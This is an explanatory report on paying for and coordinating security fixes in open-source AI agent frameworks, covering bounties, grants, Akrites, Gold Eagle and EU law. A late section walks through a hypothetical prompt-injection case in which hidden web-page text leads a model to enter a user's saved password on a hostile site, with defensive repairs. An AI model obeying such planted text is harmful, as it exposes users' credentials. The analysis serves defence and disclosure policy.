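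## Paying for the work: maintainers, funders and AI labs

Reading security reports, redesigning a faulty check and keeping a second person on call for releases all take hours that somebody has to pay for or volunteer. Most people and companies that use open-source agent software do neither.

### Why too little security work gets done

Suppose a maintainer could fix a group of flaws in an agent framework with 40 hours of redesign, saving each of the framework's 50,000 users an average of one dollar in future losses. The users would gain $50,000 in total, but the maintainer, as one of them, would gain only a dollar for a week's work. Nobody else has much reason to pay for that week, because anyone can install the improved version whoever pays for it. Economists call this the free-rider problem.

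*AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports on six authors who raised the problem for the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society of computer scientists. They cite an estimate that firms would spend 3.5 times as much on software if open source did not exist, yet most users never pay for it. Companies could contribute labour instead of money, but Steinberger told GitHub that they don't do so by default and some just keep their own modified copy of a project.

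New features attract users and investors more than preventing thefts does. OpenClaw 2.0 simplified installation and redesigned the browser app. It also added a sandbox for untrusted code but left it off by default, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), a summary of an article in The Register. The maintainers had learned from earlier complaints that restrictions are unpopular. In its post about security, OpenClaw admits that some fixes took features away from regular users, and that most of the hardening was against threats in shared setups that most users never encounter. People who run a single agent on their own laptop therefore lose convenience to make companies with shared agents safer.

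Finding a flaw also brings more credit than fixing one. In February 2026 the security company AISLE advertised its work on OpenClaw in *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures*. Fort writes there that the company's AI system had found, disclosed and fixed 15 vulnerabilities, so AISLE got publicity for repairs too. But the title mentions only disclosures, which supports Steinberger's complaint that the security industry "rewards disclosure, not repair".

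### What different owners stand to gain

Volunteers work for interest, reputation and a sense of duty. Koc, now the foundation's chief architect, told GitHub that he turned to security because Steinberger had been ignoring him. Duty can keep people working long after the work stops being rewarding. Curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, describes this in *The pressure* on daniel.haxx.se. In the first half of 2026, curl was receiving more than one security report a day. Stenberg, who typically spends 50 hours a week on curl, was working more than ever, and his wife had begun to worry. He writes that the team could ignore the reports but feels obliged to fix what it has shipped. Users benefit from that sense of obligation, but nobody can rely on it lasting.

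A venture-funded company can hire people to do the work, but it will tend to spend its security budget where paying customers would notice a failure. This may be why Browser Use quickly fixed a flaw in its main product but didn't answer the report about web-ui.

Foundations depend on donors, and their incomes differ enormously. Zorz reports that the Linux Foundation took in about $292 million in 2024, against $2.4 million for the Apache Software Foundation, whose projects rely on volunteers and sponsorship. Foundation ownership is therefore a poor guide to whether anyone is paid to fix a project. The OpenClaw Foundation does pay engineers, but their jobs depend on continued donations. It named the University of Michigan as its largest donor when it announced its launch.

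AI labs earn money when people use their models, and an agent can use a model all day. An early version of OpenClaw's introductory page listed OpenAI as a sponsor but recommended a paid Anthropic plan, partly because Anthropic's Opus 4.6 model was better at resisting prompt injection. So labs can win customers by making agents safer. But OpenClaw works with any company's models, so a fix that OpenAI pays for also protects Anthropic's customers. This gives each lab some reason to let a rival pay.

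Labs have a stronger reason to fund protections that come with their own products. OpenClaw users who run GPT models through OpenAI's Codex software also get Guardian, a control that checks individual actions. This benefits them, but it doesn't help people using another company's model. A lab's contribution benefits the public most when it goes into the shared code.

### Paying people who find flaws

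A bug bounty is a reward for reporting a real vulnerability. OpenClaw's security policy of January 2026 called the project a labour of love with "no bug bounty program and no budget for paid reports", and suggested that people help by sending code changes. The project still received well over a thousand reports in the following months, so a famous project can attract reports without paying for them.

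The curl bug bounty ran from April 2019 to January 2026. It uncovered 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid out just over $100,000, or about $1,150 per vulnerability. An outside programme, the Internet Bug Bounty, covered the rewards, and the reporting platform HackerOne hosted the bounty for free. The bounty was cheap for what it found, but the money went to the people sending reports, and curl's own team still had to read them.

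Checking reports came to cost more than paying the rewards. In earlier years, more than 15% of reports were real vulnerabilities, but in 2025 fewer than 5% were. As a result, the estimated cost of checking rose from less than $700 per real vulnerability to more than $2,000, well above the average reward. This estimate assumes that each report takes one hour to check, the low end of the OpenSSF guide's range, and that an hour costs $100.

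Stenberg tried other remedies first, according to the Linux news site LWN. He required reporters to declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. He also banned users, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped a little.

Ending the bounty seemed to work at first, as the number of reports fell substantially. In March curl moved its reporting back to HackerOne, still without rewards, and reports came in at about twice the 2025 rate. The new reports were of good quality. *High-Quality Chaos* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026) puts the confirmed share at 15–16%, slightly higher than before the wave of worthless AI reports.

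Report quality improved after the bounty ended, but the cause is unclear because curl also changed platforms twice within weeks and AI models were improving at the same time. Bounties alone do not seem to cause floods of bad reports. In HackerOne's figures, Ruby, Node and Rails, which also paid rewards, had flat or slightly falling numbers while curl's rose sharply. Stenberg could not fully explain why curl was different.

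A general bounty is still a poor first use of money for an agent project short of reviewers, because it pays for more vulnerability reports when the project already has too many. A reward for accepted fixes that include tests would be closer to what OpenClaw asked for. The project should limit the reward to flaws that maintainers have already confirmed, or people will send patches for invented problems.

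### Grants tied to security goals

GitHub's Secure Open Source Fund gives projects money and training. In its fourth session, in 2026, it invested more than $500,000 in 50 projects, including OpenClaw and LangChain, according to GitHub's *What 50 open source projects taught us about security*. Each project receives $10,000, with $6,000 paid during a three-week sprint on subjects such as threat modelling and handling vulnerabilities, and $2,000 at each of two security check-ins, after six and twelve months. Maintainers can also consult GitHub's security specialists throughout the year.

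By the end of the session, OpenClaw had written an incident response plan, checked the automated workflows that build its software and expanded its use of GitHub's security tools. Josh Lehman, one of the maintainers, told GitHub that agents can do almost anything a maintainer asks, and that he had learned from the programme what to ask for.

The same session included Starlette, whose maintainers work on it in their free time. Starlette and LangChain qualified for the same $10,000, but LangChain has a venture-funded company behind it. The training may be equally useful to both, but the cash probably makes much more difference to Starlette. A funder with a limited budget could offer companies only the training and give their share of the money to volunteers.

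#### What $10,000 buys

At an assumed $100 an hour, the $10,000 grant would have paid for 100 hours of work. OpenClaw had published about 470 advisories by mid-April 2026, so that comes to about 13 minutes for each.

Even that is generous, because maintainers also have to read the reports they reject. Steinberger said in a talk, AI Engineer's *State of the Claw*, that the project had received 1,142 advisories and published roughly 469. The grant would pay for just over five minutes of work on each report received. Reviewing every report for an hour would have cost about $114,000, not including the work of writing fixes and preparing releases.

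The calculation is also unfair to the fund because GitHub doesn't intend the money to pay for reading each report, and because the figure leaves out the value of the training. A good incident plan is useful in every later emergency, and 100 hours spent on a shared permission check might prevent dozens of future advisories. The hourly rate is only a convenient assumption. A security consultant may charge far more, and a volunteer with a full-time job may not have 100 free hours to sell.

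The grant therefore suits a specific improvement, such as a written threat model or a safer release process, but is much too small to pay for continuing work at a project as busy as OpenClaw.

### Pooled money

Larger grants can pay for people. In March 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million in grants from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services (AWS), GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. Two bodies within the foundation manage the money: OpenSSF and Alpha-Omega, which pays for security work in open-source projects. They aim to help maintainers deal with the growing number of AI-generated reports.

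Pooling reduces the free-rider problem among donors, because a lab has less reason to object to paying for a fix that also protects its rivals' customers when those rivals are paying too. AWS, which contributed $2.5 million, argues that no single company can solve the problem and that the responsibility should not fall entirely on overwhelmed maintainers. The donors also have some responsibility for the problem, since several of them sell models that people use to find the flaws.

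At $100 an hour, $12.5 million buys 125,000 hours of work, or about 60 people working full time for a year. That is a lot of help for a few dozen important projects. But Michael Winser, a co-founder of Alpha-Omega, spoke of bringing AI security help to "hundreds of thousands of projects". Even 100,000 projects would get only $125 each, enough for a little over an hour's work. Reaching that many is plausible only with shared tools. The announcement included no targets for how many projects the money would help or how much faster they would fix flaws.

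Before this announcement, Alpha-Omega had made more than 70 grants worth over $20 million. That is an average of about $290,000, enough to employ a security engineer for a year or more. According to AWS, the grants have paid for full-time security engineers, among other things. For an agent framework that needs someone to read reports every day, a grant of that size is a better model than GitHub's.

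### Staff time, free models and expert help

Companies can also lend staff. Tencent supplied full-time maintainers to work on OpenClaw's security and stability, and NVIDIA contributed engineering time. OpenClaw says Tencent also set up a direct line for sharing vulnerabilities with its internal security team. The project could then receive Tencent's findings sooner, but if information also flows the other way, Tencent could learn about unpatched flaws before other users do. A project that accepts staff from a company should write down what those staff may tell their employer during an embargo.

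Free access to AI models is cheaper for a lab to give. OpenAI lets core maintainers of public projects apply for six months of ChatGPT Pro with Codex, along with credits for using its models in their own software, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI offers open-source maintainers six months of free ChatGPT Pro*. OpenAI grants access to Codex Security, its code-checking tool, only case by case. Maintainers can use these models to sort reports and draft fixes. The offer also introduces influential developers to a product they may have to pay for after six months. A process that depends on it could stop working when access ends.

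#### Experts who bring fixes

OpenAI and Trail of Bits started Patch the Planet in June 2026. Engineers first ask the maintainers what help they want, then use AI to look for flaws. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), people reproduce every finding, remove duplicates and correct the severity before a maintainer sees it. They then write patches and tests, and the maintainers decide what to accept. A project normally gets one engineer for a week.

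In the first week the engineers opened 64 pull requests across 19 projects, and maintainers merged 37 of them, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026). The team concluded that the labor-intensive work was now confirming bugs, judging their severity and writing patches that maintainers would accept.

The programme's later totals support this. Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers* counts 2,055 reported issues across 72 codebases.

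| Stage | Issues | Share of all reported |
|---|---|---|
| No patch yet | 1,376 | 67% |
| Patch written but not merged | 207 | 10% |
| Patch merged | 472 | 23% |

Maintainers had merged about 70% of the patches the team wrote, a good rate for outside contributors. But two-thirds of the issues still had no patch, even though the programme exists to provide them. One maintainer praised the findings and added that "it will take us a while to get through them all". So far, the shortage seems to have been more of people to write patches than of maintainers to accept them.

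OpenClaw took part too. The review confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, two of high severity and none critical, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026). Some had causes relevant to any agent framework. Permissions didn't always carry over between the steps of a request, and a long-running task could keep using access that the owner had revoked. The project fixed all the findings it considered actionable and released the fixes in stable versions.

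#### Reports without the expert

Anthropic's OSS Scanner, introduced in October 2026, takes the opposite approach. It sends AI-written vulnerability reports that no person has reviewed, but only to maintainers who have signed up (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*). This gets information to maintainers sooner and requires little work from the lab, but a project could spend 100 to 800 hours checking 100 such reports at the OpenSSF guide's rates.

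Getting maintainers' consent first is much better than sending them the reports unasked. A well-staffed team may welcome the reports, but a lone developer with a backlog would do better to apply for Patch the Planet. When a lab describes the help it has given, it should count unreviewed reports separately from finished patches.

### Testing the claims

Funders tend to publish numbers that are easy to count, such as how many projects have switched on a scanner. These numbers measure activity rather than outcomes, because several steps remain before users are running a version without the flaws the scanner finds.

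| Programme | Result | What the number shows | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub's fund, third session | 99% of projects finished with GitHub's core security features switched on | Activity | GitHub, which runs the fund |
| GitHub's fund, first three sessions | 191 new CVE IDs | More disclosure, which could mean closer attention or more flaws | GitHub |
| GitHub's fund, first three sessions | More than 600 leaked passwords and keys found and resolved | Less danger, provided that the owners revoked them | GitHub |
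| Patch the Planet | 472 merged patches | Progress, but users still need a release | Trail of Bits, which does the work |
| OpenClaw's audit | Fixes in stable releases | An outcome for users who update | OpenClaw, through ClawBeat |
| Alpha-Omega's 2025 grants | Trusted Publishing available on Rust's package registry | Lasting protection for packages that adopt it | AWS, a donor |

The GitHub figures come from GitHub's *Securing the AI software supply chain*, which covers 138 projects and $1.38 million. The leaked secrets are the best evidence in the list, because a stolen key can do immediate harm and revoking it ends the danger.

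Each organisation reporting results has a reason to want them to look good. GitHub sells security tools to companies, and Trail of Bits sells reviews. OpenAI has especially close ties to OpenClaw and runs the programme that audited it. These interests don't make the 24 findings doubtful, since outsiders can inspect the fixes, but they are a reason to want someone else to decide which findings were "actionable".

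GitHub gives no comparison group, so its figures can't show what the projects would have done without the fund. Maintainers who apply for security training probably care more about security than most. Reports also rose sharply across GitHub in 2026, so a funded project would probably have published more CVE records that year anyway.

GitHub could easily run a fair test of the fund if more suitable projects apply than there are places. It could choose among them by lot and offer the rest a place in the next session, so nobody would lose a place because of the test. Suppose the median time to fix a flaw then fell from 40 days to 20 in the funded projects, and from 40 to 25 in those still waiting. The fund would account for about five days of the improvement, not 20. With 50 projects in a session, one very busy project could distort the averages, so GitHub would need to combine several sessions.

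### Public money and the shortage of reviewers

The usual argument for public funding is that security upkeep benefits people who have no connection to any donor. In *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source*, Quintin (2026) of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, notes that PHP runs on nearly 70% of websites but depends on a small number of volunteers in their free time. Quintin wants corporations to contribute money and people. But companies have benefited from open source for decades without giving enough, and a government can pay for dull maintenance even if it doesn't help sell an AI model. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, a public body, already funds open-source infrastructure, and GitHub lists it among the partners of GitHub's own fund.

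Government support can also be unreliable, as when the CVE Program nearly lost its funding in 2025. Grant applications and audits take time that a lone developer may not have, and a public grant to a venture-funded framework could pay for work its investors should have covered. Governments would get more for their money by funding shared components such as Starlette, package registries and test tools, which many agent projects use but few companies want to take responsibility for.

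More money may not produce more reviewers. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux kernel developer, said in the announcement of the $12.5 million that "grant funding alone is not going to help solve the problem". He thought OpenSSF could help because it had people and resources to assist with sorting reports. The ACM paper makes a related point, that AI has made code easy to write but a person still has to judge whether it belongs in the project. A newcomer needs months to learn a codebase well enough to do that. Hiring quickly also means giving strangers access, a risk demonstrated by the XZ Utils back door.

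Stenberg is more hopeful about money. He wants more companies to buy support contracts so that curl can pay more developers to share the work, though he writes that for the short term it is "a little late". OpenClaw's experience supports him, since the foundation hired its first engineers from the project's own community and they already knew the code. Money can turn experienced part-time maintainers into full-time ones fairly quickly, if the project has such people and they want the job. If it doesn't have them, a grant has to pay for training, and the funder shouldn't expect results within a few months.

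Funders can also pay for work that reduces the amount of reviewing. Trail of Bits found that the security documentation of pyca/cryptography, a Python encryption library, was "dramatically effective" at reducing false alarms from AI tools. The writer of such a document needs to know the project well, but would probably need no more than 100 hours. For many agent frameworks, this would be the best use of a $10,000 grant, and it would save time on every later report.

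### Terms a funder could set and check

A funder doesn't need access to secret reports to tell whether a grant is working.

| Term | How to check it |
|---|---|
| Two named people share responsibility for reading reports, with paid hours | Send a harmless test report to each repository and time the reply |
| The project publishes a threat model and keeps it current | Compare it with the default settings in the latest release |
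| Users can install a fix no later than the public notice, except during attacks | Compare the advisory's date with the package registry's |
| The project reports how many confirmed flaws lack a released fix, and the age of the oldest | Ask for the totals every three months, without technical details |
| Advisories with the same cause become less common | Read a sample of advisories from before and after the grant |
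| No donor gets private access to flaws or a promise that its model will be the default | Publish the grant agreement |

Paying maintainers for each security report they close would reward them for rejecting real flaws, and paying for each advisory would reward them for splitting one flaw into several. A fixed deadline for repairs could lead to narrow patches like those that failed at PraisonAI. It is safer to pay for people's time and a few specific improvements, and to use the measurements to decide whether to renew the funding.

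GitHub's schedule is a sensible starting point because it holds back 40% of the money for the later check-ins. With a longer grant, the funder could pay for each quarter in advance, so that volunteers don't have to work before they are paid, and give six months' notice before ending the grant. The funder should also budget for an independent reviewer. On a grant of $290,000, 3% would pay for 87 hours of checking at the same $100 rate, enough to test the reporting channels and compare several dozen fixes with their release dates.

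## Coordinating fixes across projects

Money and staff help a project repair its own code, but fixing some flaws requires several groups to act together. Suppose a dozen agent frameworks have copied the same faulty login code. The first project to publish a fix shows attackers what to look for in the other eleven. If several people find the flaw, they may each plan to disclose it on different dates. If one of the twelve projects has no maintainer, nobody will fix its copy.

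Maintainers also depend on others to get a fix to users. OpenSSF's *The PHP Security Wake-Up Call* (2026), a guest post about the flaws that PHP fixed in October, points out that product vendors have to include the fix in what they supply, and operators have to install it.

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has long brought together people who find software flaws and the suppliers of that software. It runs cases on VINCE, a platform it developed in 2020, where the two groups can discuss a flaw privately. If a supplier doesn't respond, CERT/CC can publish a notice without it, according to CERT/CC's *For Reporters*. CERT/CC coordinates this process, but someone else has to write the fix.

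### How Akrites is meant to work

The Linux Foundation launched Akrites on 25 June 2026 to provide engineers as well as coordination. Akrites has 19 founding members, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, the bank Citi and the security company Chainguard (Linux Foundation, 2026).

Christopher Robinson of OpenSSF, who is also Akrites' chief technology officer, says in TFiR's *AI Finds Open Source Vulnerabilities in Hours* that OpenSSF's community proposed a shared response team four or five years ago, but the need did not seem pressing. Then programmes such as Anthropic's Glasswing gave large companies access to stronger models, and the companies found flaws in other people's software but had no agreed way to report them. Glasswing had verified at least 129,000 flaws by October, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026).

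Akrites' response team is supposed to receive each finding, confirm it, merge it with any duplicates, prepare a fix and arrange for everyone to publish at the same time. Finished fixes go back to the original project on its maintainers' terms. In *Some Changes to GNOME Security Tracking*, a thread on the public mailing list oss-security, the team's director, Perron (2026), wrote that by default the team would have a patch ready before disclosing anything. Larger projects could keep their existing reporting procedures.

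Perron also wants to involve maintainers early in writing the fix, which is hard to combine with having a patch ready first. A team that works alone may write a patch the maintainer would never accept, but contacting the maintainer too early gives them another unfinished report to deal with. The team could avoid both problems by asking one short question about which kind of repair the project would accept.

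Such a team could have offered Starlette's volunteers a tested patch and asked LiteLLM's developers to try it before release. That might have shortened the 81 days between the proposed patch and the fixed version.

#### Who hears about a flaw first

Linux distributions, which package software for their users, already get some early warnings. Once a project has fixed a flaw, it can share the fix with a private list of distributors, who prepare and test their packages before publication. Perron wrote that Akrites was looking into working with this list. In the open letter *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together*, Akrites' founders also promise to help operators of critical infrastructure and say they will measure success by how many systems have the patch.

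Early access to fixes works less well for agent frameworks. Most users install them from npm or PyPI rather than through a distributor, and a project can't share a secret with all of them. A company that hosts agents for thousands of customers has a good case for seeing a fix a few days early, because it can protect them all at once. The case is weaker if a company only wants to protect itself, since it would gain a head start over everyone else.

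The founders acknowledge that each additional recipient also makes a leak more likely. If each organisation that knows about a flaw independently had a 2% chance of leaking it during the embargo, the chance of at least one leak would be about 6% with three organisations (1 − 0.98³) and about 45% with thirty. Robinson told TFiR that Akrites prefers open-weight models for analysing flaws, partly to avoid sending confidential findings to a shared commercial service.

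A framework's maintainers can warn all users equally by announcing the date and severity of a coming security release without naming the part of the code it will change. This reveals little that attackers could use and lets even a hobbyist set aside an hour to update.

### What Akrites has done since launch

Robinson had received thousands of reports by mid-August and estimated that 30% were duplicates, according to *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September* (Poireault, 2026). If there were 3,000 reports, merging the duplicates would still leave 2,100 to check and perhaps fix.

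The team had also finished a first draft of its software, which is based on VINCE and adds language models to spot duplicates and draft patches. Experts from member companies were about to test the security of the system, which will hold many unfixed flaws. Robinson expected the software to begin taking automated reports in September and planned to release it as open source. Akrites does not appear to have published a count of completed fixes since then, so it is too early to say whether it saves maintainers time.

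Akrites will have limited capacity. Each member must lend between one and ten engineers and pay a fee, so the 19 founders would supply between 19 and 190 people. If each fix took one engineer a working day, 190 engineers would need about two years and eight months to fix the 129,000 flaws Glasswing found. Many of those flaws may be in commercial software or already fixed, but Akrites will still have to choose which projects to help first.

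### The maintainer of last resort

The most disputed part of the plan concerns projects that don't fix their own flaws. In July, Gentoo Linux developer Eli Schwartz wrote on the oss-security list that Akrites would take over from projects that weren't "fast enough" and publish its own fixed versions of their software. Schwartz had only heard this, and Perez (2026) replied in the same thread to ask where Akrites had said so. Schwartz also complained that companies were offering to replace maintainers after failing to fund them for 20 years.

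David Wheeler (2026), who works at the Linux Foundation, replied with the text of the announcement, which limits the role of last resort to critical packages with no active maintainer. He noted in the same message that he does not work on Akrites or speak for it.

Wheeler is right about the text, but people could still disagree about who counts as active under it. Starlette's maintainers were slow to release their fix but clearly active, so Akrites could not have stepped in. Browser Use's web-ui is harder to classify, because its releases pointed to an active maintainer, but its developers left a private security report unanswered, which suggests it might not have had one.

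The DropTimes' *Akrites Sets Coordinated Model for Open Source Vulnerability Response* describes people on the forum Hacker News raising the same problem. They asked how Akrites would treat maintainers it couldn't reach, and whether companies might use it to pressure projects. Akrites could answer much of this by publishing a rule that it must try to reach a maintainer through several channels and, if that fails, give public notice and observe a waiting period. It could also promise to return control if the maintainer comes back.

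Schwartz's complaint about money is harder to answer. The head of the Rust Foundation, one of the founding members, expects Akrites to bring maintainers financial support, but the announcement does not specify an amount.

An open-source licence lets anyone publish a repaired copy of a package, but users who install it under the old name will keep getting the old code unless the registry transfers the name to the new maintainer. Control of the name would be just as useful to an attacker, as the XZ Utils case showed, so registries should be slow to transfer it. Control of the code is not enough to fix a remote MCP server, because only the person running the server can update it.

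Akrites plans to repair only the latest version of an abandoned package, and the next flaw would need the same effort again. Robinson's plan to look for long-term maintainers for such projects is more useful than repeated emergency patches. If nobody wants the job, telling users to switch to something else may be the safest option.

### Gold Eagle and the other coalitions

The US government has its own clearinghouse for reports of flaws, Gold Eagle. The White House (2026) announced it in July under a June executive order and stated that it was already receiving and prioritising vulnerabilities. *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026) describes the software, which came a month later, as a tool that receives reports, helps check them, removes duplicates and opens cases in VINCE. CISA intends it to supplement private efforts, and Robinson said that Akrites was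 talking to the people behind it.

Gold Eagle coordinates fixes but can't order a company to make them, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). Geller (2026) reported in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* that experts found the government's promises overblown but thought the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

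*White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, notes that at launch the government had not said who would take part, how it would choose software to test, or how long participants would keep findings to themselves. The last question is the most important for an open-source project, because most of its users are outside the programme and would stay exposed while participants prepared.

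Companies also have reasons not to report flaws. Shane Barney, the security chief at Keeper Security, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that there was little detail about legal protection for those who report a flaw voluntarily, especially one without a fix. The executive order also gives a role to the National Security Agency, which gathers foreign intelligence and could use an unfixed flaw for its own purposes. A maintainer outside the United States might reasonably prefer to report to Akrites, which Robinson describes as a neutral international body.

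Several industry groups formed around the same time. IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat launched Lightwell in May with $5 billion in backing. A Red Hat engineer told Poireault that Lightwell's mission is to meet the needs of Red Hat's enterprise customers. Chainguard announced Athena in June, less than two weeks before Akrites. SecurityWeek's *Linux Foundation Unveils New Open Source Security Project Akrites* describes it as a coalition of more than two dozen financial and technology organisations that wants to deal with flaws before they are made public.

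| Initiative | Who takes part | Who sees flaws early | Who gets the fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akrites | Organisations that lend engineers and pay fees | The response team and the project's maintainers, then some distributors | Everyone, through the original project |
| Gold Eagle | US agencies and companies that volunteer | Participants, for a period the government had not set at launch | Government and private defenders, with a focus on critical infrastructure |
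| Lightwell | IBM and Red Hat | Probably the two companies' engineers | Red Hat's enterprise customers, and perhaps others |
| Athena | Financial and technology organisations | Probably the members | Members, and others if the fixes go back to the original projects |

Athena and Akrites share many members, so a maintainer could receive reports of the same flaw from both, which is the duplication they exist to prevent. Chainguard belongs to both and said it would work with the Linux Foundation on a shared response team, which should reduce that risk.

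NVIDIA introduced another group, the Open Secure AI Alliance, in July. Its name suggests that it fits agent software more closely than the other groups do, but doesn't show which projects can get help. Before sharing details of unfixed flaws, a framework's maintainers should ask who would see them.

### Whether "critical" includes agent tools

Akrites' founders connect critical software with critical infrastructure, such as banking, telecommunications and utilities. The launch announcement also lists hospitals, governments and AI labs as dependent on such software. These descriptions don't exclude young projects, but they make a project's importance depend on who already uses it.

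Starlette should qualify easily because so many other products contain it. LiteLLM has a good case because companies use it to hold the keys to their AI accounts. Browser Use would qualify if a bank, for example, built a service on it. OpenClaw is a less clear case because it began as a personal assistant, but its supporters OpenAI and Red Hat are founding members of Akrites and could argue for including it. A lone developer with a popular MCP server probably has neither an important customer nor a sponsor.

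Gold Eagle also focuses on critical infrastructure, so it would probably prioritize the same projects. Lightwell's stated mission would cover an agent framework once Red Hat's enterprise customers depended on it. SecurityWeek's description of Athena includes no criteria for deciding which software is critical, but Athena would likely start with its members' own systems.

This way of choosing projects works for software that spreads slowly. But an agent framework can reach hundreds of thousands of people within months, before any hospital relies on it, and each of them may have connected it to their email and bank account. Akrites could add a second test, based on what the software can do, for projects that become popular before they become infrastructure. A program that holds logins, runs commands and reads text from strangers would qualify once it had enough users, for example 50,000.

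### Whether AI flaws need a different system

These programmes mostly deal with flaws that AI finds in ordinary software. Flaws in AI systems themselves may result from a combination of the model, the framework and the way someone has set them up.

In their guide for OpenSSF and CNCF, Aniszczyk and colleagues argue that AI changes the speed of attacks, reports and fixes, but not the fundamentals of open-source security. Programs should still have only the access they need and expose as little as possible to attackers, and people should still disclose flaws in a coordinated way. The guide also concedes that disclosure has worked at a human pace for 25 years and that nobody updated the process before the new models arrived.

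Robinson co-wrote the guide a month before becoming Akrites' technology chief, and Akrites' approach is consistent with it. Akrites adds people and software to the existing process without replacing it. Both Akrites and Gold Eagle build on VINCE, which is some evidence that the existing process can be expanded.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) argues that ways of reporting flaws in general-purpose AI lag far behind those in software security. It proposes a standard report form, broad disclosure programmes at AI companies with legal protection for researchers, and shared infrastructure that passes each report to everyone the flaw may affect. One of its main reasons is that an attack on one company's model often works on another's, so a report to a single company leaves the rest uninformed.

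#### One flaw with three owners

A hypothetical flaw in the flight-booking agent shows where the two positions differ. The browser tool passes on page text that users can't see. The framework adds it to the prompt and lets the model enter a saved password on any site. The model provider's newest model follows such hidden instructions in 30 of 100 attempts, up from 5 of 100 for the previous one. As a result, a hostile page can steal the password.

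| Who can act | Repair | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Browser tool's maintainers | Leave out text that people can't see | The attacker can put the instruction in visible text |
| Framework's maintainers | Tie each password to its own site | The model can still misuse other tools |
| Model provider | Train the model to resist such text | Some attempts still succeed |

The provider's fix is the least certain. Suppose training brings the attack success rate back to 5%, and the agent visits 20 hostile pages. If each attempt is independent, the chance that the model follows at least one hostile instruction is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The framework's fix prevents this theft even when the model follows one. It applies the old principle of limited access, so OpenSSF's position rightly gives it priority.

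Existing institutions could handle much of the reporting as well. The finder could ask CERT/CC to open one case for all three organisations and help them agree on a date. The framework and the browser tool have version numbers, so each can release a fix and publish an advisory in the usual way.

The model provider fits this process less well. Its policy may not cover prompt injection, and if it runs the model on its own servers, it can change the model's behaviour without releasing a new version. An advisory that names a fixed version would then be of little use, so the provider could instead publish how often the attack succeeds before and after the fix. A standard form like the one Longpre and colleagues propose would help.

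Their case for wider distribution is also strong. Other frameworks may let a model enter passwords anywhere, and other companies' models may obey the same text. In a CERT/CC case, the developers might hear nothing before publication unless the finder had also tested their products or CERT/CC thought to invite them. But sending full details to thirty organisations on the first day would create the leak risk calculated earlier. It would be safer to tell the three known owners first, then any others whose products fail a private test by the coordinator, and everyone else once the framework's fix is out. The provider could continue training its model after publication, because the password's safety would no longer depend on the model.

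This would require changing the existing system more than creating a separate institution for AI. VINCE could handle such a case if model providers joined it and accepted success rates in place of version numbers. Akrites is well placed to try this because its members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and its platform is based on VINCE. It would first have to widen its mission, which Robinson describes as getting reports to open-source maintainers and making their fixes available to everyone.

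## Setting legal duties

Joining Akrites is voluntary, so a company that sells a vulnerable agent can stay out. Lawmakers can require more, but they have to decide whom to require it from. The licence of a free agent framework usually disclaims all liability, and the person who wrote the faulty code may be a volunteer in another country.

A security duty could fall on the developer, who can change the code, or on a company that sells a product built on it. It could also fall on a steward, such as a foundation, that keeps the project going without selling it, or on the organisation that deploys the agent and decides which accounts and machines it can reach. EU law puts most of the burden on the seller, a little on the steward and usually none on an unpaid developer. The United States mainly regulates what its own agencies buy and patch.

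### Roles under the Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers software and hardware that someone supplies in the EU "in the course of a commercial activity", even free of charge. A manufacturer is a person or organisation that develops such a product, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. An open-source steward is a legal person, other than a manufacturer, that gives sustained support to specific open-source software intended for commercial use and ensures its viability. The act places no duties on people who contribute code to projects they are not responsible for.

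The hard part is deciding what counts as commercial. Charging for the software does, and so can charging more than cost for support, using free software as a platform for selling other services, or accepting donations that exceed the project's costs. Regular releases, financial support from companies, and uploading code to GitHub or a package registry do not make a project commercial by themselves.

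The European Commission published its interpretation of the Cyber Resilience Act, with 67 practical examples, on 27 July 2026 (*Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*). The guidance isn't binding, so a court could disagree with it. The trade magazine Open Source For You reports that the guidance treats paid enterprise editions as commercial, along with donations that users effectively have to make to get the software or essential updates.

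| Role | Since 11 September 2026 | From 11 December 2027 | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Report exploited flaws and severe incidents | Secure design, fixes and long-term support | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Steward | Probably nothing, though official sources differ | A written security policy, cooperation with regulators and limited reporting | None |
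| Outside contributor, or developer of unmonetised software | Nothing | Nothing | None |
| Organisation that only uses the software | Nothing under this act | Nothing under this act | None under this act |

The maximum fine for a manufacturer is €15 million if its turnover is €600 million or less, and rises with turnover above that. A large AI lab could therefore face a much bigger fine than a start-up, but €15 million would be enough to close most start-ups. National authorities must consider a company's size when they set the fine.

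As first published, the stewards' exemption covered the fines in paragraphs 3 to 9 of the article on penalties but left out paragraph 2, which contains the largest ones. In June 2025 the Council circulated a correction changing the range to paragraphs 2 to 9 (Council of the European Union's *Legislative Acts and Other Instruments* (2025)). The omission was evidently a drafting error, since under the act's preamble stewards are exempt from fines for any infringement and member states should not impose other financial penalties on them.

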